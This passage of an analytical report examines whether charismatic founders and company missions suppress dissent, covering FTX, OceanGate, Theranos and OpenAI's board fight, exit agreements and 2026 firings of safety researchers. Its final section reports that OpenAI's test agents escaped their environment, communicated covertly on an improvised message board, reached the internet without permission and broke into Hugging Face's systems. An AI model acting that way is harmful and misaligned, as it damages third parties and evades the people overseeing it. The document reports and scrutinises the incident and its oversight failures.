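The staff who walked out in 2018 included committed effective altruists who shared Bankman-Fried's mission and still objected, which is evidence against the idea that believers stay silent. Later, trust in Bankman-Fried himself seems to have mattered more. Adam Yedidia, a college friend who worked at FTX, testified that he learned in mid-2022 that Alameda owed FTX's customers about $8 billion. He asked Bankman-Fried whether things were all right, and Bankman-Fried told him that the company was no longer "bulletproof". Yedidia stayed because he trusted his friends to deal with it.

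Investors had other reasons to be enthusiastic. The venture capital firm Sequoia published an admiring profile in September 2022 that credited Bankman-Fried with a "savior complex", but in its account of his pitch, the firm's partners were thrilled by his plan for an app that would let people do anything with their money. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months examining FTX before investing, and lost $275 million. Investors were also afraid of missing out on a company whose value was climbing fast, and would have been whatever its founder planned to do with his fortune.

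The charities come closest to confirming the suspicion. In 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had repeatedly warned leaders of effective altruism about his conduct, beginning in 2018. Those leaders continued to work with him and accept his money. However, the warnings were about recklessness and dishonesty, not stolen deposits, which came later. The charities also couldn't see FTX's accounts, and they had an obvious reason not to quarrel with such a large donor, whatever he believed. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

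The mission may have done more damage to the founder's own caution. In a March 2022 interview, Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was willing to repeatedly play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each round multiplies the expected value (the average over all possible outcomes) by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 840. Someone who judges bets only by expected value can therefore accept a series of them that almost certainly ends in ruin.

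In her testimony, Ellison connected this outlook to the crime. She said Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian who judged actions by their results and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit with that approach, and that working with him made her more willing to lie and steal. She was hoping for a shorter sentence, so she had a motive to blame his influence. Still, few employees of failed companies have described under oath how a founder's ideals changed their behavior.

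### Why failures alone prove little

These cases alone don't show that charismatic founders are dangerous. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 startups with risky products end in disaster, and investigators find that 16 of those 20 had charismatic founders.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charismatic founder | 16 | 784 | 800 | 2% |
| Other founder | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |

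In a hypothetical group of 1,000 founders, 20 lead companies that fail, and 16 of those 20 are charismatic. If 800 of the 1,000 founders are charismatic, the failure rate is 2% for both charismatic founders and the others, so charisma makes no difference. If only 300 are charismatic, about 5% of them fail, compared with about 0.6% of the others. If 950 are, the figures are about 2% and 8%, and charisma would look like a safeguard. Nobody can tell these situations apart by studying only the failed companies.

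Charismatic founders are probably common among startups that raise a lot of money, because persuading investors takes charisma, especially before there is a product to show. The three companies also got more attention than most failures. Netflix made a documentary about OceanGate, and a dull company that sold a faulty medical device would be less likely to get one.

People also describe leaders differently depending on the results. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich showed in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985) that people are more likely to attribute a company's performance to its leader when the results are extremely good or bad than when they are middling. In *The Halo Effect* (2007), Phil Rosenzweig traced press coverage of Cisco, which journalists praised for its vision during the boom of the late 1990s and criticized for arrogance soon after its share price fell. Holmes's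 black turtlenecks and steady gaze reminded magazine writers of Steve Jobs in 2014, but after 2015 people saw them as signs of a con artist. Ratings of founders' charisma based on articles written after a collapse will therefore tend to reflect what the journalists already believed.

SpaceX, which Rush wanted to imitate, shows how much the label can depend on luck. Its first three rockets failed between 2006 and 2008, and the company was nearly out of money when the fourth reached orbit. If that one had failed too, Elon Musk might now be remembered as delusional for promising to take humanity to Mars. SpaceX was risking money rather than lives, though, because those first rockets carried no people.

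Submersible operators that didn't fail offer a rough comparison with OceanGate. The NTSB lists nine other active crewed submersibles that can dive below 4,000 meters. All nine had a classification society's review or followed a military standard, and *Titan* had neither. This suggests that outside checks were the important difference, though none of the nine carried paying passengers, so their operators may have felt less pressure to dive. Stanley, another bold founder, also piloted uncertified submersibles, but by his own account he made 127 dives in one of them before taking a paying passenger down to 2,000 feet.

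Rush's talk of a religion, his director's remark about an explorer mindset and Ellison's testimony all connect a founder's ideas to particular decisions, which counting cases can't do. These records make it hard to argue that the founders' stories had no effect on those decisions. But they don't show how often such stories do harm, or how many founders with equally grand stories listened to their engineers.

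### Fraud and honest overconfidence

The law treats the three founders differently, and anyone looking for lessons should too. Fraud means deliberately deceiving people to get something from them, whereas an overconfident founder believes a claim that is wrong. Charisma could help a fraudulent founder persuade people, or surround an overconfident one with admirers who confirm the mistake.

Bankman-Fried's case is the clearest. He told the jury that he had made mistakes but hadn't meant to steal. But Ellison testified that she prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a worried lender, and that he chose one that hid the borrowing from FTX. He would not have needed seven versions if he had made an honest mistake. FTX's customers later recovered much of their money, partly because the bankruptcy managers sold an early stake in the AI company Anthropic at a large profit. The judge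 compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins, and did not accept the recovery as an excuse.

Holmes is a more mixed case. In 2022 the jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so, acquitted her on four counts concerning patients, and couldn't agree on three others. She admitted adding drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos had written. She may have lied to buy time, believing that the machine would eventually work.

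Rush probably believed the hull was safe, since he was inside it when it failed, but he was less honest about the evidence. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had intentionally inflated *Titan*'s record by counting 49 dives made with the first hull, which had been scrapped. If Rush had survived, Coast Guard investigators would have referred him to the Justice Department for manslaughter, according to gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul*. The manslaughter statute covers deaths from negligence and doesn't require prosecutors to prove an intent to deceive.

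A sincere founder can therefore mislead people about the details while believing the main claim, and that sincerity makes them harder to stop. Auditors can catch a false balance sheet, and FTX might have collapsed sooner if its investors had insisted on seeing where customers' deposits were. At OceanGate, confirming that Rush was honest would not have made the hull safe. The company needed someone who understood the strain data and had the power to stop *Titan* from diving.

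AI companies resemble OceanGate more than Theranos in this respect. Millions of people use their products every day, so users would soon notice a model that didn't work. But the companies largely judge their own safety tests, so an overconfident founder could misread the results in good faith. The outcome would then depend on whether employees noticed the error and anyone with authority listened.

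## Has belief in the founder or the mission silenced dissent at OpenAI?

Belief in the mission has not stopped OpenAI's employees from criticizing their leaders, and many critics have cited the mission as their reason. People who kept quiet have mostly given other reasons, including confidentiality agreements, the risk of losing their shares, and fear of how Sam Altman or the company would react. The letter in which nearly the whole staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023 is the best evidence of devotion to a founder, but the people who signed it also stood to gain a lot of money if he returned.

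### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a company to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of that company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. OpenAI's primary duty under its 2018 charter was to humanity.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Greg Brockman, the cofounder who chaired the board, quit the same day.

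Many employees suspected that the board had removed Altman because of a disagreement about safety. Sutskever told them that the board was doing its duty to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, some took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety, security, finances or malfeasance, and blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, also denied that it had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

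By Monday, employees were circulating a letter to the board in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" and complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The letter had more than 700 signatures within three days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and eventually about 740, or about 96% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

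Altman gave the revolt some help. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* cites an investigation by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that Altman flew home the day he was fired and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Altman, however, has said that he was going to accept the firing until others fought back. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that he would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

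The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days. In Weber's terms, this looks like a victory of personal over legal authority, but Altman's supporters could also get jobs elsewhere. Fortune (2023) attributes the outcome to the threat of a brain drain, which became credible when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI.

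### The review and the testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is weaker than finding that he had been candid.

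Toner, one of the former directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that employees were scared to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied by citing the WilmerHale review and noting that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. But if employees were afraid to oppose Altman, the number who asked for his return is poor evidence against Toner's other claims.

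Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He didn't show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he sent it as a self-deleting email because he feared leaks.

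Sutskever, a cofounder with a seat on the board, had kept a serious objection quiet for a year. He was also perhaps the company's most fervent believer in AGI and had led the staff in chanting about it. His belief in the mission didn't make him trust Altman, and he said he kept quiet for tactical reasons. His testimony also helps Altman in one respect, because much of the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked some of the stories with the people involved.

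*OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz's later review of the evidence, concludes that Altman deserved to be fired. He argues that Altman lied to board members about what their colleagues had said to force out Toner, a director he disliked. Toner had coauthored a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's restraint. If this account is correct, Altman tried to remove her soon after she had publicly criticized the company for not being cautious enough. The published summary of the WilmerHale review doesn't mention the episode.

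A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict didn't settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

### Why did almost everyone sign?

Altman's admirers could treat the letter as a spontaneous vote of confidence, and many employees did seem fond of him. Over the weekend dozens of them posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on Twitter, and he replied with hearts. He had hired many of them, and under him the company had gone from a little-known laboratory to the maker of the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

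Employees also had money at stake. Before Altman's firing, OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a company valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned and the staff had left. After his return, OpenAI gave employees an extra month to join the sale, according to news coverage collected by the blogger Gwern.

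Peer pressure probably added names too. That December, *Business Insider* reported that some employees had felt pressured to sign and that many did not want to work at Microsoft. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared the letter to the Anticharter, a document that people in communist Czechoslovakia feared losing their jobs for not signing. The comparison is unfair in one way, because AI researchers who lost their jobs in 2023 could easily find others. But people who don't sign become more conspicuous as the list grows.

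Suppose 450 of the 770 employees badly wanted Altman back and signed the letter at once, while the other 320 had mild doubts or no opinion. If 290 of those 320 signed when they saw that most of their colleagues had, the letter would have had 740 signatures, as the real one did, although only 58% of the staff felt strongly about it. The last few hundred names on a nearly unanimous letter are therefore weak evidence of what the signers privately thought.

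Employees could have signed the letter out of devotion, for money, under pressure or for the sake of the mission, which a company that had lost most of its staff couldn't have carried out. The letter can't show which of these mattered most. The careers of two prominent supporters are more informative. Jan Leike and Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's long-term safety work, both joined the campaign to bring back Altman, and Leike publicly called for the board to resign that week. Six months later both men left the company, and Leike accused it of neglecting safety, so neither had become a lasting follower of Altman.

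### Leike's resignation and the exit agreements

Leike and Sutskever ran the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power. He also said that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

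Leike used the language of OpenAI's believers to criticize the company. He told its employees to "learn to feel the AGI", a phrase Sutskever used to chant, and to act with the seriousness their work called for. His belief that AGI was coming soon gave him a reason to object to the company's priorities.

Other people who worked on safety and policy left around the same time. According to Fortune, one of them, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, suggested that the company was sowing divisions among its critics. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. These departures fit the last step in the theory that charisma silences people. But several of those who left moved to Anthropic, which was recruiting safety researchers, so some may have left for a better job.

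The day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Two sets of papers that *Vox* reviewed gave the employee seven days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from share sales, and because its shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, those excluded might never be able to sell theirs. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

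Altman apologized. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents containing such provisions, including some he had signed. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but a chief executive is still responsible for what he signs. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

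These agreements explain former employees' silence much more simply than devotion to Altman does. Someone could give up criticism to keep a few million dollars without believing in him or the mission. The agreements also make the record before May 2024 hard to interpret. An outsider who noticed how rarely former employees complained could have concluded that OpenAI was a happy place, when some of them couldn't afford to criticize it.

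Current employees may have faced a related problem. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Senator Grassley (2024), who has worked on whistleblower law for decades, wrote to Altman that he worried the agreements "may be stifling" legally protected disclosures. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

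### "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies to support open criticism and to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

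Only four of the signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four stayed anonymous. Seven months earlier, hundreds of their colleagues had signed their names to a letter attacking the board. Both letters criticized people in authority, but Altman's supporters had the backing of Microsoft, most of the executives and nearly all their colleagues.

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. Confidentiality obligations, the signers' main complaint, could explain the vagueness, but so could the lack of a specific scandal to report. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline for employees.

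Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the board a memo calling the company's security inadequate. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing sensitive material. He also said a company lawyer had asked whether his team was loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing during the board crisis.

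Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #8* that the accusation was "at best a pretext" if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete. He notes Aschenbrenner's claim that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations with outsiders were normal. OpenAI disputed much of Aschenbrenner's account and said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. The only public evidence of the question about loyalty comes from Aschenbrenner. If it was asked as he describes, someone at the company was treating support for Altman as relevant to an inquiry about a document.

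### The 2026 petition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, later wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that 394 of the signers were OpenAI employees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

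The petition shows that OpenAI's staff could publicly support slower AI development, but signing it hardly defied the company's leadership. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Altman's name was missing, but that OpenAI's corporate account shared the petition with what looked like an official endorsement. Around the same time, Altman said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, gave a 30% chance to the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the petition and had kept their chief executives' names off it to make it look like a grassroots effort.

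The signers also asked governments, not OpenAI, to act. An employee could sign without criticizing any of Altman's decisions or asking OpenAI alone to delay a product. OpenAI had several thousand employees by then, so most didn't sign, but they may have held back out of disagreement, indifference or caution.

### The president's super PAC

Employees challenged one of their founders more directly over politics. Brockman, who had returned as OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backed candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Some employees thought Leading the Future undermined OpenAI's public support for safety rules. They also objected to some of the company's lobbying, such as its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded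 AI companies from liability.

In May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the super PAC at a tense meeting, according to one of them who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI said in a public statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, welcomed the statement and said publicly that he disliked many things he had heard about the super PAC. OpenAI also dropped its support for the liability bill and endorsed a stronger one.

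OpenAI said in its June statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, that employees were free to give money to political causes in their personal capacities. By July, seven current employees had taken the opposite side from Brockman, giving more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to oppose Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One of them, research engineer Cerón Uribe, told WIRED that his four years of research on AI's social harms would have "gone to waste" without rules to hold companies accountable. He criticized Brockman by name while still working at OpenAI.

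At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and attributes the change to pressure from staff. This is a clear case of employees opposing a founder and getting their way, over money that was his to spend.

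Employees' influence on OpenAI's wider change of policy is harder to judge. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers said they had helped push OpenAI toward supporting regulation. A spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the growing capabilities of OpenAI's technology ultimately drove its policies. Executives also had political reasons to change course, because a backlash against AI was growing and some regulation looked inevitable.

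Even employees who are free to ask questions depend on executives for accurate answers, and OpenAI may also not have told its staff everything. The head of a group affiliated with Leading the Future had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of its funders. OpenAI and the super PAC both denied this.

One reason Curi gives for the researchers' boldness is their bargaining power, which has little to do with the mission. The best AI researchers are so scarce that rivals have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Both here and in the 2023 revolt, staff could risk challenging people in power because they could easily get jobs elsewhere. A junior employee or someone whose visa depends on the job may not have that advantage.

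### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the day after reports of Brockman's retreat, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. On October 9 it wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

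Each of the three gave a different version. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning people can follow enough of a model's reasoning to catch dangerous behavior. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and had kept his managers informed.

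Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's inbox, which she had for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that the department did not. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about a less monitorable model to *The Information*, and pointed out that the story had hurt their work.

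OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. This detail comes from a letter that 20 Democratic members of Congress sent Altman on October 29, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. People use disappearing messages to leak secrets, but also simply to protect their privacy. Without knowing what the messages contained, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a reasonable rule.

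A company with valuable secrets has good reasons to enforce its information rules, even against people with admirable motives, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. Staff who work with outside safety groups have more chances to break these rules, so several dismissals among them don't prove that OpenAI was targeting critics. A fair test would compare their treatment with how OpenAI handles similar breaches by people who don't criticize it. The members of Congress asked Altman whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

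In another disputed case earlier that year, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, presents the firing as an example of a company dismissing safety warnings. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised and was based on a complaint about her treatment of a colleague, which she denied.

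The October firings could discourage dissent even if they were justified. In Reason's account of a just culture, people need to know which conduct will be punished. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Writing such rules would take the company little effort and wouldn't require it to discuss the three cases.

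Their claim that former colleagues had become afraid to speak is plausible but hard to check, and they had a personal interest in making it. At least some people kept talking, since Forlini found that the firings had caused continuing debate inside the company. The members of Congress, citing *The New York Times*, said two employees also warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives answered that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The reported reason for overruling the employees was therefore the launch schedule rather than belief in the mission.

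### Whistleblower law

The law protects some AI workers who report dangers, but mainly when they report to the authorities or their own company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers to retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Senator Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationwide and prevent companies from making them waive those protections. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when no action has followed an official report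 or the public faces imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco who shares a worry with METR or Redwood Research has less protection, because neither is a public authority.

### One mission, two uses

The dismissed researchers wrote that before their firing, "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly," and they called this part of what had made OpenAI special. They said its mission had been "central to our lives" and urged their former colleagues to hold the company to it. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the sentence that employees had posted in support of Altman in 2023.

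Both sides in the 2023 boardroom fight appealed to the mission. The directors believed their duty was to humanity and that the company's survival came second. The employees who wanted Altman back accused the directors of not caring about the mission. A LessWrong commenter was struck by how many people, including OpenAI employees, took Toner's appeal to the charter as proof that she was a zealot, even though Altman had helped write the charter.

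A mission to benefit all of humanity is vague enough to support either side. It also gives employees a standard independent of the founder, so they can disobey Altman and still feel loyal to OpenAI. We would expect this from Weber's idea of routinization, because once a leader's vision has become a written charter, followers can use the charter against the leader. A founder who asked only for personal loyalty would be harder to oppose from within.

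Some former employees think that the mission also helped management. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to submit arguments in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's plan to weaken the nonprofit's control. One, Todor Markov, called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining the company. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and was angry about the exit agreements. In his account, idealists may keep working and arguing, rather than fall silent, at a company whose decisions they rarely change, because they believe that it is basically on their side.

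The number of employees willing to take part in public action has varied widely and seems to have depended on where the company's leaders stood.

| Action | Current OpenAI employees taking part | Position of OpenAI's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Letter demanding Altman's return (2023) | About 740 | Most executives in favor, the board against |
| "A Right to Warn" (2024) | 4, all anonymous | Agreed that debate was important |
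| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | 394 | Apparently endorsed by the company |
| Donations to Guardrails Alliance (2026) | 7 | The president funded the other side |

The comparison is rough, because giving money costs more than signing a letter and the company grew several times larger between 2023 and 2026. Still, hundreds of people took part when most of their leaders approved, and only a handful did when most leaders disapproved. Ordinary career caution would produce this pattern in any company, with or without a charismatic founder.

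Belief in the mission may have had more influence on what employees object to. Korbak and colleagues wanted outside auditors, models that people can monitor, and the freedom to talk to experts. They wrote about how to navigate "the path to superintelligence" safely, not about whether OpenAI should be on that path. Leike likewise asked his colleagues to take AGI more seriously, not to stop building it. People who think no company should build superintelligence are unlikely to apply to OpenAI, and employees who come to think so tend to leave. Employees can therefore argue loudly and sincerely while almost none of them question the company's purpose.

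## How do AI companies respond when someone finds a weakness?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company understood what its agents were doing. Once it understood, it told the public within about a day.

OpenAI says the delay happened partly because people who saw warning signs didn't get them to the people in charge. Months earlier, two employees had complained about weak monitoring, and executives had answered that tests had to move fast. No public account shows anyone ignoring a warning because of Sam Altman's vision of the future, though a founder's sense of urgency can affect a release schedule without anyone mentioning it.

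### Before the breach

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. It could presumably have asked for the work to stop. OpenAI hasn't said who was on the team, what they thought of the behavior or whom they told.

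On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and to the message board. They could have recommended stopping the test, but advised that this wasn't required. OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning, but they may have mistaken the activity for a normal part of the test.

The agents kept going, and late on July 4 they overloaded a shared software system until it failed. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the system, so they took it offline, canceled the agents' passwords and rebuilt it. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on July 7, and by early July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

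The leaders responsible for the July 5 response could have kept the tests shut down, but according to OpenAI they didn't know about the message board. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote later. Yet the on-call staff had connected the message board to the tests eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. WIRED asked OpenAI why the employees who knew hadn't told Stuckey and other executives, but got no explanation.

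This gap probably affected the decision to restart. Fixing one flaw makes sense when a single test gets out of hand, but it is a poor response to a group of agents that share what they learn, because they can find the next flaw together.

### After the breach

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know whose. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected its data.

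OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19. On July 20, responders found that the agents had collected the same passwords Hugging Face had reported stolen, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees the message board (about May 26) | On-call staff link it to the tests and let them continue (June 27) | About 32 days |
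| On-call staff let the tests continue (June 27) | OpenAI opens a security incident (July 5) | 8 days |
| Testing resumes (July 7) | Agents reach the internet again (July 8) | About 1 day |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (July 11) | OpenAI detects suspicious activity (July 19) | 8 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion (July 20) | OpenAI tells the public (July 21) | About 1 day |

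OpenAI's quick disclosure deserves some credit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the company's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI may have been slower to disclose a related incident in which no victim had gone public. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about it.

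OpenAI took longer to release the details than to admit what had happened. On July 29, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on August 26. Five weeks isn't long to investigate a complicated attack. By then, attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had sent it a subpoena.

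In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of a mistake, and legal risk may explain the difference.

OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published 91 pages. But it asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those dates cover the agents' attack but not the human decisions in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, so almost everything the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

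### The training pause and the Astra delay

In its safety framework, OpenAI promised that if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Within days of the disclosure, outside experts were asking whether OpenAI's models had already passed that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

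On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level. It slowed Astra's development and delayed its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

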